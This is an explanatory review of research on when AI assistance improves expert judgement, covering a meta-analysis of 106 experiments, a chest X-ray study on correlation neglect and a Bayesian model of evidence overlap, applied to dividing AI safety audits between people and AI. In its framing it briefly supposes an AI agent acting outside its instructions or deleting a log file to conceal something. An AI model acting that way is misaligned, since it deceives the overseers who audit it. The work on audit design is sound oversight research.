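# When AI assistance helps or hurts expert judgement, and how to divide safety audits between people and AI

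## Audit-style judgements and how human–AI combinations are scored

Experts who look for faults, such as radiologists, fact-checkers and people who inspect AI systems, increasingly work with AI that does the same job. Researchers compare the expert alone, the AI alone, and the assisted expert, who sees the AI's output and then makes the decision. On average, assisted experts do better than they would without AI, but worse than the expert or the AI alone, whichever is stronger. The size of both effects varies widely with the task, the AI and the person. A safety audit is a structured examination of an AI system, its outputs or its records for dangerous or unintended behaviour. It consists of many separate judgements, so these findings matter to whoever decides which of them go to people, which to AI and which to both.

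### What the judgements have in common

An audit-style judgement means checking a case against a standard and deciding whether something is wrong with it, usually when most cases are fine. A radiologist looks at a chest scan and decides whether it shows a tumour. A fact-checker reads a politician's claim about unemployment and decides whether the figures support it. An auditor reads the transcript of an AI agent (a model that works through a task over many steps, running commands and opening files) and decides whether the agent did anything outside its instructions. The transcript may come from ordinary use or from tests by an investigator agent, an AI agent that investigates how another AI model behaves.

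These three jobs share the same difficulties. Problems are rare, so reviewers spend most of their time on sound cases. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A missed tumour can kill someone, while a false alarm leads to a second appointment and two weeks of worry. But colleagues will stop reading a reviewer's warnings if too many are false alarms.

The correct answer is often uncertain as well. A biopsy can settle what a suspicious scan shows, but people whose scans look clean don't get biopsies, so missed cases are discovered late or never. Two competent fact-checkers can disagree over whether a claim is false or merely misleading. There may be no test that settles whether the agent in the transcript deleted a log file to tidy up or to conceal something. In such cases, researchers tend to treat the majority opinion of a panel as the right answer, although panels also make mistakes.

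### Error rates, confidence and reliance

Suppose an auditor reviews 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 contain a real problem. The share of transcripts with a problem, here 2%, is the base rate. Sensitivity is the share of problem transcripts the auditor flags, and specificity is the share of sound transcripts the auditor leaves unflagged. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the auditor catches 18 of the 20 problems and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound transcripts, so only about 27% of the 67 flags are correct. The auditor's overall accuracy is 94.9%, which is lower than the 98% someone would get by passing every transcript unread.

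Plain accuracy can be a very poor measure of audit-style judgements, but many experiments on human–AI combinations use it.

An AI is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This matters because confidence is often the only clue an expert has about whether to believe the AI on a particular case. But the confidence also has to differ between the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. An AI that gave every one of the 1,000 transcripts a 2% chance of containing a problem would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the 20 that do.

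An expert can rely on AI too much or too little. Over-reliance, which psychologists also call automation bias, is accepting AI output that is wrong. Under-reliance is giving correct AI output less weight than its accuracy warrants. The same person can do both, accepting a mistaken all-clear on one transcript and dismissing a correct warning on the next. Readers can't distinguish these errors in a study that reports only how often people followed the AI, because following it is sometimes right.

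### Two meanings of "better together"

Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Task | Expert alone | AI alone | Expert with AI | Augmentation? | Complementarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 85% | 80% | Yes | No |
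| B | 80% | 75% | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 80% | 90% | 78% | No | No |

The treatment effect is the change in a person's performance caused by AI assistance. On task A, a hospital that compared its doctors with and without the tool would find a ten-point improvement. Using the AI without the doctors would have added five more points. That second comparison is relevant if the hospital could actually use the AI alone. Where a person must make the decision, by law or as a precaution, the treatment effect may be the only thing worth measuring.

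Complementarity requires that the expert and the AI make different errors, and that whoever combines their answers can tell which one to take. If each is right on 80 of 100 cases and they fail on the same 20, choosing between their answers can't score above 80. If they never fail on the same case, at least one is right every time, and a perfect chooser would score 100. In that second case, they agree, correctly, on 60 cases and disagree on 40. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would yield 20 more correct answers on average, for a total of 80. This is no better than either alone, so any gain has to come from knowing whose answer to take.

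Most experiments let the assisted expert decide when to rely on the AI. Designers can instead use a rule, such as confidence-based routing or selective automation. Confidence-based routing sends each case to the AI or to a person according to how confident one or both are. In selective automation, the AI decides some cases alone and people get the rest. Experts who decide for themselves when to rely on the AI also risk correlation neglect, which is treating their own evidence and the AI's prediction as independent when they rest partly on the same information.

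### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their search of three databases found 5,126 papers. To qualify, a paper had to describe an original experiment and report how well the human, the AI and the two together performed, with enough statistics to calculate the size of the difference. The 74 papers that qualified contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because many experiments had several conditions. These criteria excluded the many studies that never test the AI alone, as well as tasks that a person or an AI cannot do at all without the other.

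One study may measure accuracy and another the size of an error, so their raw results can't be averaged. Hedges' g puts them on a common scale. It subtracts the baseline's mean score from the combination's, divides by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between participants) and corrects slightly for small samples. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If participants' accuracies on some task had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean the combination scored about 2.3 percentage points below the baseline.

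Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, human–AI combinations performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than the human alone (g = +0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). The typical experiment therefore resembled task A, with augmentation but no complementarity. Results varied widely, however, and 140 of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy favoured the combination over both of its members.

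Much of the variation in results is associated with whether the human or the AI performed better alone. In the 121 effect sizes where the human was better, combinations outperformed both the human and the AI alone, beating the human by about 0.46. In the 249 where the AI was better, combinations did worse than the AI alone by about 0.54. People still improved more over their own unaided work when the AI was the better performer (0.74) than when they were (0.40).

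When results differ between experiments, the cause could be almost anything that differed between them. One of the pooled experiments, by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, is useful because it ran several tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. On classifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

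Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because people who are better at a task are also better at noticing the AI's mistakes. Malone gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The results fit this explanation reasonably well. Someone who sided with the AI in nearly four out of five disagreements over hotel reviews, regardless of which of them was right, would score 69%. Siding indiscriminately could not produce the 90% for birds, because it always gives a score between the person's and the AI's, so the people classifying birds must have had some idea of when to trust themselves.

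Combining person and AI could have improved accuracy a lot on the reviews too. If their errors had been independent, at least one would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The real errors may well have overlapped more, so these are rough upper limits. But the people classifying birds got most of the way to their limit, while those judging reviews ended up less accurate than the AI they were working with.

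Audit-style judgements are decision tasks, where participants choose among options or give a number, and human–AI combinations did worse on these tasks in this pool. They averaged −0.27 against the better of the human and the AI alone. Tasks of creating text or images averaged +0.19, though with only 34 effect sizes the interval included zero. Tasks with a yes-or-no answer, the closest match to "is something wrong here?", averaged −0.53. That last figure and the split by who was better alone call for a little caution because neither comparison was preregistered.

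Two popular remedies, showing people an explanation of the AI's output and showing them its confidence, had no detectable effect on average. Fixing in advance who does which part of the task might work better, but only three experiments had tried it. In one, a model classified the images on which it was expected to be more confident than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. In another, physical therapists corrected the AI's analysis of a patient before it produced its assessment, and accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people who edited AI-drafted summaries ended up with slightly worse ones than people who wrote from scratch. The pooled effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is still unclear whether dividing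 the task in advance helps or hurts.

### How far the averages carry

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) object in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the pooled experiments predate the strongest language models and rely heavily on simple classifiers, so their effect sizes may not hold for work with current systems. They also point to the heterogeneity of 97.7%, which means that nearly all the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling noise. An average of such varied effects is a poor forecast for any particular new case.

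The breakdowns by type of AI and by year support the objection. Combinations with simpler statistical models averaged −0.59 relative to the better member, and those with deep learning averaged −0.02. The yearly average rose from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the human supervision of AI, also notes that the studies of 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect in either direction. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have got better at designing studies that bring out complementarity, but they call the trend suggestive at most.

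Another problem is that crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, supplied 164 of the 370 effect sizes. A crowdworker judging hotel reviews for a few minutes has neither the training nor the responsibility of a radiologist. The +0.64 for augmentation is probably somewhat too high, because tests for publication bias suggest that studies in which people improved with AI were more likely to be published. The tests show no such bias in the −0.23, but it is slightly too negative because using the higher of two noisy scores as the baseline makes the baseline look a bit better than it is.

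The most serious objection for auditing came from a referee before publication, and it appears with the replies in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The first version of the manuscript covered only 25 papers and included new experiments on writing web pages with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The referee argued that we keep people in high-stakes decisions to guard against rare catastrophic errors, not to raise average performance, so a score based on the average misses their main purpose. In the referee's view, a failure rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a software system.

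The authors replied by adding a comparison with the human alone, for settings where full automation isn't an option, and by recommending composite scores that weight errors by how serious they are. That concedes the point more than it answers it. None of the 370 effect sizes was re-scored by severity, so we can't tell from the pooled results whether people catch the few errors that matter most, and catching those is nearly the whole purpose of a safety audit. The objection doesn't show that people do catch them, either. That is an open empirical question, and the relevant measure is sensitivity on the serious cases.

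Other referees had more effect on the final paper. One found the sample too narrow, and the authors expanded it from 25 papers to 74 and dropped their own experiments. Another objected to "weak synergy", the original name for augmentation, arguing that Photoshop and Google also make people better at things and nobody calls that synergy. A third asked for separate results for stronger humans and stronger AI. The reversal remained in that analysis, with +0.39 when humans were stronger and −0.53 when AI was stronger.

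Newer AI has not obviously changed these results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a meta-analysis of more recent studies, including studies of generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier pool. AI agents find the studies, extract the results and update the estimates. The meta-analysis also finds that, on average, human–AI combinations do better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Dividing the labour was associated with better outcomes. Extraction by agents is a new source of error, but the agreement with a pool compiled by hand is somewhat reassuring, and it makes the earlier result harder to dismiss as specific to weak classifiers.

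### When complementarity can occur

The earlier example of the two 80% performers has a general form. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider experts who give their own answer, see the AI's, then settle on a final one. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. If we assume for now that experts never change their answer when the AI agrees with them, only the disagreements matter. The combination beats the AI if experts overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. It beats the unaided expert if experts switch to the AI's answer rightly more often than wrongly. Complementarity holds exactly when both conditions are met.

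The paper counts the patterns in seven clinical data sets. In one, radiologists judged knee scans, and in another, endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel.

| | Knee scans | Bowel video clips |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right, AI wrong, expert keeps own answer | 202 | 954 |
| Expert wrong, AI right, expert keeps own answer | 238 | 251 |
| Expert wrong, AI right, expert switches | 46 | 827 |
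| Expert right, AI wrong, expert switches | 21 | 540 |
| Accuracy: expert alone / AI alone / together | 76% / 80% / 77% | 77% / 73% / 80% |

The radiologists changed a wrong answer to a right one 46 times and a right answer to a wrong one 21 times, so they improved slightly on their unaided work. But they overruled the AI wrongly 238 times and rightly only 202 times, so they remained less accurate than the AI alone. The endoscopists did better than both their unaided work and the AI alone. In 95% of the knee-scan readings, either the radiologist or the AI was right to begin with, so cases where both were wrong did little to hold the radiologists back.

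Complementarity appeared in three of the seven data sets. In all three, the experts were better than the AI alone, though by only a point in one of them. In the other four, the AI was better. This is the same reversal as in the meta-analysis, but in trained clinicians. However, five of the seven data sets used a simulated AI whose outputs the researchers had arranged, and the two that used real systems were both among the three that showed complementarity. Seven data sets from one line of research are too few to conclude much from that.

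Across the four failures, experts kept a wrong answer when the AI was correct 1,339 times and gave in to a wrong AI only 169 times. Under-reliance was therefore far more common than over-reliance, perhaps because committing to an answer first made experts less willing to change it. Campagner and colleagues instead call the failures a "dominance trap", suggesting that a strong AI makes people defer and stop correcting it. The diagnosis matters because they recommend slowing people down and making them think before they accept advice. Such measures guard against over-reliance, and it is hard to see how they would help radiologists who already ignore the AI when it is right.

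Experts sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI, and the general version of the theorem allows for this. The gains from handling disagreements well must then exceed the experts' net loss from abandoning shared answers. In a study of spinal X-rays, orthopaedists abandoned a shared answer 26 times and were wrong to do so 16 times. Their accuracy with the AI still reached 88%, compared with 79% for the orthopaedists alone and 78% for the AI alone, because they handled disagreements so well.

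These conditions concern the answers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead models how good the AI has to be when a person makes imperfect use of its advice. In the model, the AI helps the person once its capability passes one threshold, and would do better without the person once it passes another. Complementarity exists only between the two, so the first threshold must be lower than the second. The more the person and the AI rely on the same information, the narrower this range becomes, because the lower threshold rises and the upper one falls. When they share little information, the lower threshold disappears and even a weak AI helps. If the model is roughly right, complementarity on a given task could be a phase that ends as the AI improves, unless the person has information that the AI lacks. This result is theoretical, and how long such a phase would last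 in practice is unknown.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) directly measures how much combining people and AI could improve safety judgements, using 3,957 items from eight data sets in six safety-relevant domains. AI alone was right on 65.3% of the items. Committees of unassisted people were right on a further 12.7%, where the AI was wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore reach 78.0%. On items held back for testing, this ceiling was higher for people paired with either Sonnet or Gemini than for the two models paired with each other, which suggests that human errors differ from AI errors in a way that a second AI doesn't replace. None of the methods tried, whether assisting the raters or routing items between people and AI, captured the gain consistently. The errors differ enough for a combination to help, but again we lack a way to tell whether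 the people or the AI are right on a given item.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, doubt that complementarity can serve as the standard of success by itself. They argue that it has little theory behind it and can be established only once the right answers are known, so it can't help an auditor reading a transcript decide which judgement to trust. It is also purely relative, so a very poor expert and a very poor AI achieve complementarity if they do slightly better together than either does alone. A gain over the whole data set can also conceal a loss for some subgroup. Finally, complementarity ignores the size of the gain and the time, training and attention needed to achieve it.

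They propose treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as whether it stays reliable when the AI changes. They also propose looking for gains that justify the resources they require. The complaint about timing seems less damaging than the others, since it applies equally to accuracy and any other score that needs the right answers. The complaint about resources is harder to dismiss in a safety audit, where a team that takes twice as long per transcript to gain one point of accuracy reads half as many transcripts.

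## Why AI predictions did not improve chest X-ray readings on average

Pooled results can show that experts assisted by AI usually do worse than the better of the expert or the AI alone, but not what goes wrong when experts combine the AI's answer with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this in an experiment with professional radiologists. The AI outperformed most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make their readings more accurate on average. The researchers attribute this to the radiologists giving the AI too little weight and treating its prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. They conclude that most X-rays should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The experiment provides much weaker support for that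 conclusion than for the finding that AI predictions did not improve accuracy on average.

### The experiment

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through teleradiology companies, which read scans for hospitals remotely. The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that various conditions were present, then decided whether each likely condition called for treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad conditions, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the space around it).

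The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each condition from the X-ray alone. Radiologists usually also have a clinical history, with the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The history can change the diagnosis. A cloudy area in the lung of someone with a persistent cough suggests pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

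Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the clinical history and some with both. This 2×2 design separates the effect of the AI from the effect of the history. Of the 227 radiologists, 159 never saw the same patient twice. Another 33, all staff at the Vietnamese healthcare system VinMec, read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The repeated readings in these last two groups show how a radiologist's answer about the same patient changes when the AI's prediction is available.

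The radiologists were familiar with the AI. Before starting, they read about its accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer questions about the tool correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

To decide which answers were right, Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A condition counted as present if the specialists' probabilities averaged above 50%. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel.

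### No average gain from AI, and a small one from the clinical history

The AI alone outperformed 78% of the radiologists on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random case with the condition receives a higher probability than a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, and statistically combining its answers with the radiologists' raised the score only slightly, to 0.88.

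| | X-ray only | Effect of AI predictions | Effect of clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the panel's verdict | 0.226 | +0.003 (not significant) | −0.009 |
| Distance from the AI's prediction | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 (not significant) |
| Reading time | 154 seconds | +6 seconds | +8 seconds |

If the panel found a condition present and a radiologist gave it a 70% probability, the radiologist's answer was 0.3 away from the panel's verdict. The radiologists clearly used the AI's predictions, which brought their answers about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the panel's. The clinical history brought their answers 4% closer to the panel's. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI. *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average covers radiologists whom the AI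 helped and others whom it hurt, and that experience did not reliably predict which.

The claim about the average has become firmer over time. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) wrote in their original abstract only that AI predictions did not "uniformly increase diagnostic quality", while the August 2026 version reports no improvement on average. The model of how radiologists weigh evidence now uses gradient-boosted trees instead of the random forest used in the November 2025 revision. The recommendation to send cases to a radiologist or to the AI, but rarely to both, has not changed since 2023.

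Measuring accuracy by distance from the verdict rewards overconfidence. Suppose a condition is present in 30% of cases that look a certain way. A radiologist who honestly reports 30% every time will have an average distance of 0.42, while one who always reports zero will have a lower average, 0.30. But the radiologists' follow-up decisions, which are either right or wrong, show the same pattern of gains and losses across cases, so this flaw in the measure doesn't account for the results.

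The AI counted as more accurate than most radiologists because its readings were closer to those of five specialists on a Mount Sinai panel. Its rank depends on who defines the right answer. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the consensus of the other participants who had the clinical history, the AI fell from the 78th percentile to the 43rd. This alternative favours the participants, who may share habits that the panel doesn't have, but the two groups did disagree. They reached the same verdict in 88.9% of cases, only slightly more than the roughly 85% that would result from declaring every case clear, since the panel found a condition in only 14.7% of cases. When asked whether a patient was abnormal at all, the panel's answers classed 19% of patients as abnormal, while the participants' classed 51%.

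The finding that AI gave no average gain holds up better than the finding that the clinical history helped. In six alternative analyses, which used different standards or recalibrated answers, AI changed the distance between radiologists' answers and the standard by −0.006 to +0.019. The benefit of the history is less secure than the abstract suggests. In cases where the panel's average was clearly above or below 50%, the history reduced the distance by only 0.004, which is within the margin of error. The panel also had the history, so some of the benefit may come from giving radiologists the same notes as the people who set the answers.

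### Gains when the AI was confident, losses when it was not

The average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction improved the radiologists' answers when the predicted probability of a condition was below 20%, but worsened them when it was in the middle of the range. The AI seldom gave a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how radiologists respond to confident warnings, which are the outputs that matter most in audits.

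Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by how confident the radiologists were without AI. The AI helped when they were unsure and hurt when they were confident that a condition was absent. This evidence is weaker than the results sorted by the AI's prediction, because some of the apparent harm could be noise. A radiologist who happens to give an unusually low probability on one reading will probably give a higher one next time, with or without AI. The AI's prediction is the same each time, so sorting by it avoids this problem.

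More information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, since they can always ignore it. The losses in the middle of the range therefore suggest that the radiologists used the predictions incorrectly.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A radiologist who weighed the evidence correctly would follow Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to apply with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have the condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in a patient with the condition as in one without it. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. The AI then gives a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 6.

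If the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that the AI's prediction is based on something unrelated to the shadow, the radiologist should multiply again. The odds become 24 to 9, or 73%. But the AI's prediction may be partly based on the same shadow. In the extreme case, its ratio of 6 already accounts for everything the radiologist saw. The correct odds are then 6 to 9, or 40%, so the AI's prediction raises the radiologist's odds by a factor of only 1.5.

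Correlation neglect means answering 73% in both situations. It is an easy mistake because agreement between two readers feels like independent confirmation. Agarwal and colleagues use the slightly broader term "signal dependence neglect", which means ignoring any statistical dependence between the human's evidence and the AI's.

The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. The experiment's model describes how they changed their minds with two numbers, b and d:

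*log odds with AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds without AI*

A correct reader has b and d both equal to 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that leaves out whatever the reader already knew. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, which means they counted the AI's evidence at about a quarter of its strength and their own at nearly full strength. They also estimated that the radiologists' ratio did not adjust for evidence the radiologists shared with the AI. The table applies a b of 0.26 to the example and, for simplicity, keeps d at 1.

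| | Evidence is independent | AI's evidence contains the reader's |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 73% | 40% |
| Correlation neglect only | 73% | 73% |
| Underweighting only | 41% | 33% |
| Both errors | 41% | 41% |

When the AI's evidence includes all of the radiologist's, the two errors nearly cancel, so the radiologist is almost exactly right by accident. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, without also teaching them about shared evidence, would move them from 41% towards 73% and make them less accurate.

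The errors don't always cancel. Suppose the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 6, and again reflects everything the radiologist saw. The correct odds are now 2 to 9, or 18%, so the radiologist should come down from 31%, because the image as a whole is weaker evidence of disease than the shadow alone suggested. But a ratio of 2 is still above 1, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as fresh evidence goes up, to 47% at full weight. Underweighting the prediction makes the rise smaller, to 35% at a quarter weight, but the estimate still moves in the wrong direction.

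This explains why uncertain AI predictions do harm. A prediction of 30% is well above the base rate for these conditions, so on its own it looks like a reason for concern, but a radiologist who already suspected the condition may need to lower their estimate after seeing it. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' probabilities on average, although it should have lowered them.

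Agarwal and colleagues also prove that if d is 1 and the reader allows for shared evidence, underweighting the AI can waste some of the benefit but never makes decisions worse on average. The reader's estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough, so a reader who weighted the AI correctly would have changed the same decisions, and perhaps others. Overweighting the AI or ignoring shared evidence (correlation neglect) can make decisions worse. Readers in the experiment underweighted the AI and neglected correlation, and only the second error can account for the harm.

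### Evidence for the two errors

The researchers compared three versions of the model on 11,420 pairs of answers, in which the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without AI. The version with correlation neglect fitted much better than the two in which radiologists allowed for shared evidence, with a misfit score of 3 against 29 and 32 (lower is better).

They also used the model to sort the readings by how correlation neglect should affect them. In 22.5% of readings, it should push the radiologist in the wrong direction, and AI increased the distance from the panel's verdict by 0.042. In 25.1%, it should push the radiologist in the right direction without going too far, and AI reduced the distance by 0.095. In the other 52.4%, the direction should be right but the radiologist might overshoot, and AI increased the distance by 0.032. The average of these effects, weighted by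 each group's share of readings, is about +0.002, close to the overall average. The sorting again relies on the radiologists' noisy unaided answers, which probably exaggerates the differences between groups somewhat.

Radiologists' fear of being sued for missing something is a simpler explanation, but it accounts for only part of the result. That fear would lead them to report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's. This would explain why their estimates rose when the AI was uncertain, but not why they fell, and became more accurate, when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

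The evidence that radiologists underweight the AI's predictions is weaker. Their stated probabilities don't match how often the panel found a condition, and this miscalibration could explain part of what looks like neglect of the AI. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided answers for it, the estimated weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence. Radiologists would then be discounting both almost equally, with little sign of a bias against the AI in particular. Correlation neglect remained the best explanation after the correction, although every model fitted much worse. The researchers preregistered the experiment but not the procedure for choosing between models.

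### From two errors to a division of cases

Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the best way to assign cases. Their policy uses only the AI's prediction to decide whether each case goes to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who sees the prediction, whichever has the lowest combined cost of errors and radiologists' time. They set the cost of a radiologist at $10 per patient, with or without AI, and treated the AI as free. They counted a false alarm half as much as a missed diagnosis, which is roughly the trade-off implied by the radiologists' own follow-up decisions.

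A radiologist assisted by AI is rarely a better choice than the radiologist or the AI alone. When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, its prediction improves the radiologist's answer, but the AI's own answer is even better and takes none of the radiologist's time. When the AI is uncertain, the radiologist is more accurate than the AI, and seeing the prediction makes the radiologist less accurate.

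For airspace opacity, the AI decides almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists take up to 51% of cases, most of them without AI. If a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, assisted radiologists who combined the evidence correctly would take 79% of cases and the AI the other 21%. The advice to keep radiologists and AI apart therefore holds only if radiologists keep combining the evidence incorrectly.

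Nobody has tried this policy on radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated its results from readings in which radiologists received a random mix of cases. Under the policy, radiologists would know that they were receiving mostly cases that were difficult for the AI, so being sent a case would reveal something about the AI's prediction even if the prediction was hidden. They might then take more care or suspect disease more readily. The researchers acknowledge that people may respond to such a system in ways their calculation leaves out. Members of the same group later tested the idea on fact-checkers.

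The policy also handles only one condition at a time. A radiologist who looks at an X-ray for one condition can check for a dozen others, so letting the AI rule out airspace opacity saves little time if somebody has to open the image anyway. The time savings are most believable when the referring doctor wants an answer to one specific question. CheXpert's performance also varied by condition. It ranked above 89% of radiologists on atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) but above only 43% on pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall).

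The dispute over the right answers matters more for how many cases the AI should decide alone than for the average effect. That number depends on how much better the AI is than the radiologists, and by the participants' own consensus it was slightly worse than the typical radiologist. The researchers repeated the calculation for a second condition and with different time costs, but not with a different standard for the right answers. Using the participants' consensus would probably give the AI fewer cases.

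Radiologists may also learn from using an AI. In the experiment, they read between 60 and 240 cases each and never found out whether they were right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The weight people give to an AI can evidently change a lot with use, so an estimate from a few sittings may not describe a department that has had the tool for years. Patient mortality did not change, and agreement rates alone can't show whether the radiologists' greater acceptance of the AI's findings was an improvement.

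The experiment tested only one AI, CheXpert, which was several years old when the latest version of the paper appeared. CheXpert provides a probability without explaining it or marking the image. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their advice may not apply to generative AI, which can give reasons and answer questions. Reasons might show a radiologist which evidence the AI has already used, which a probability alone does not, but they might also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

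### How overlap limits the usefulness of assistance

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, correlation neglect also explains why assistance helps only when the AI's ability is within a certain range, which narrows as the overlap between the AI's information and the human's grows. The paper models a large number of equally informative clues about an unknown quantity. The human and the AI each have some of these clues, and the ability of each depends on how many it has. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The human knows how good the AI is but counts the shared clues twice.

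The effect of assistance is the value of the AI's new information minus the cost of misusing it. Write *p* for the strength of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* for the strength of the human's evidence, *a* for the strength of the AI's and *λ* for the overlap. With *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*, the expected squared errors are:

- human alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1/(*p* + *a*)
- assisted human: 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*²

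The second term for the assisted human is the penalty for overlap. When the overlap is below 50%, the AI contributes more new clues than repeated ones, so even a weak AI helps. Above 50%, the AI helps only if *a* is greater than (*p* + *h*)(2*λ* − 1). A weaker AI makes the human perform worse, because it mostly repeats clues the human already has, and the human mistakes the repetition for confirmation.

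The next table gives the resulting range when *p* and *h* are equal. It shows the AI's strength as a multiple of the human's, so 1 means they are equally good.

| Overlap | Assistance helps the human above | AI alone is better than the assisted human above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 1.06 |
| 75% or more | No useful range | No useful range |

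At 25% overlap, an assisted human is the best choice until the AI is more than two and a half times as good as the human. At 70%, an assisted human is the best choice only if the AI is between 0.8 and 1.06 times as good as the human, a range that a single new model could skip entirely. From 75% upwards, the best choice is the human or the AI alone, whichever is better, which resembles the advice from the X-ray experiment.

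In the model, progress in AI doesn't much change the overlap between the clues the AI uses and the clues people use. An AI that picks up more clues from the same sources becomes stronger, but the share of its clues that people already notice stays about the same. A new source of data, such as a different kind of scan, could change the overlap, and so could a change in what people spend their time looking at.

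Overlap in evidence is especially important when problems are rare. In the paper's example, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient and the other's reading is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. A second flag raises it to 83% if their evidence is independent, but leaves it at 6.5% if they have exactly the same evidence. When an auditor and an AI agree that a transcript is suspicious, the overlap in their evidence could be anywhere between these two extremes.

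The model leaves out underweighting, which the X-ray experiment found alongside correlation neglect. A reader who discounts the AI also discounts the repeated clues, which makes the reader harder to mislead but reduces the benefit of a good AI. If the human in the model gave the AI 26% of its proper weight, the overlap at which a weak AI starts to do harm would rise from 50% to 87% by the same algebra. But the AI alone would also overtake the assisted human sooner. At 25% overlap, it would do so once it was about 1.5 times as good as the human alone, instead of 2.6 times.

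The overlap in the X-ray experiment could well have been high, since CheXpert used only an image that the radiologist also saw. But no one has yet measured the model's overlap coefficient across real tasks, so its thresholds illustrate a mechanism and can't be used to determine whether a particular hospital or audit team is above or below them. The paper's main practical suggestion is to train AI to predict what people miss rather than what they already know, and this doesn't depend on exact values. An AI that searches logs the auditor has no time to open should overlap less with the auditor than one that gives a second opinion on the same transcript.

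## Which radiologists AI helped and which it hurt

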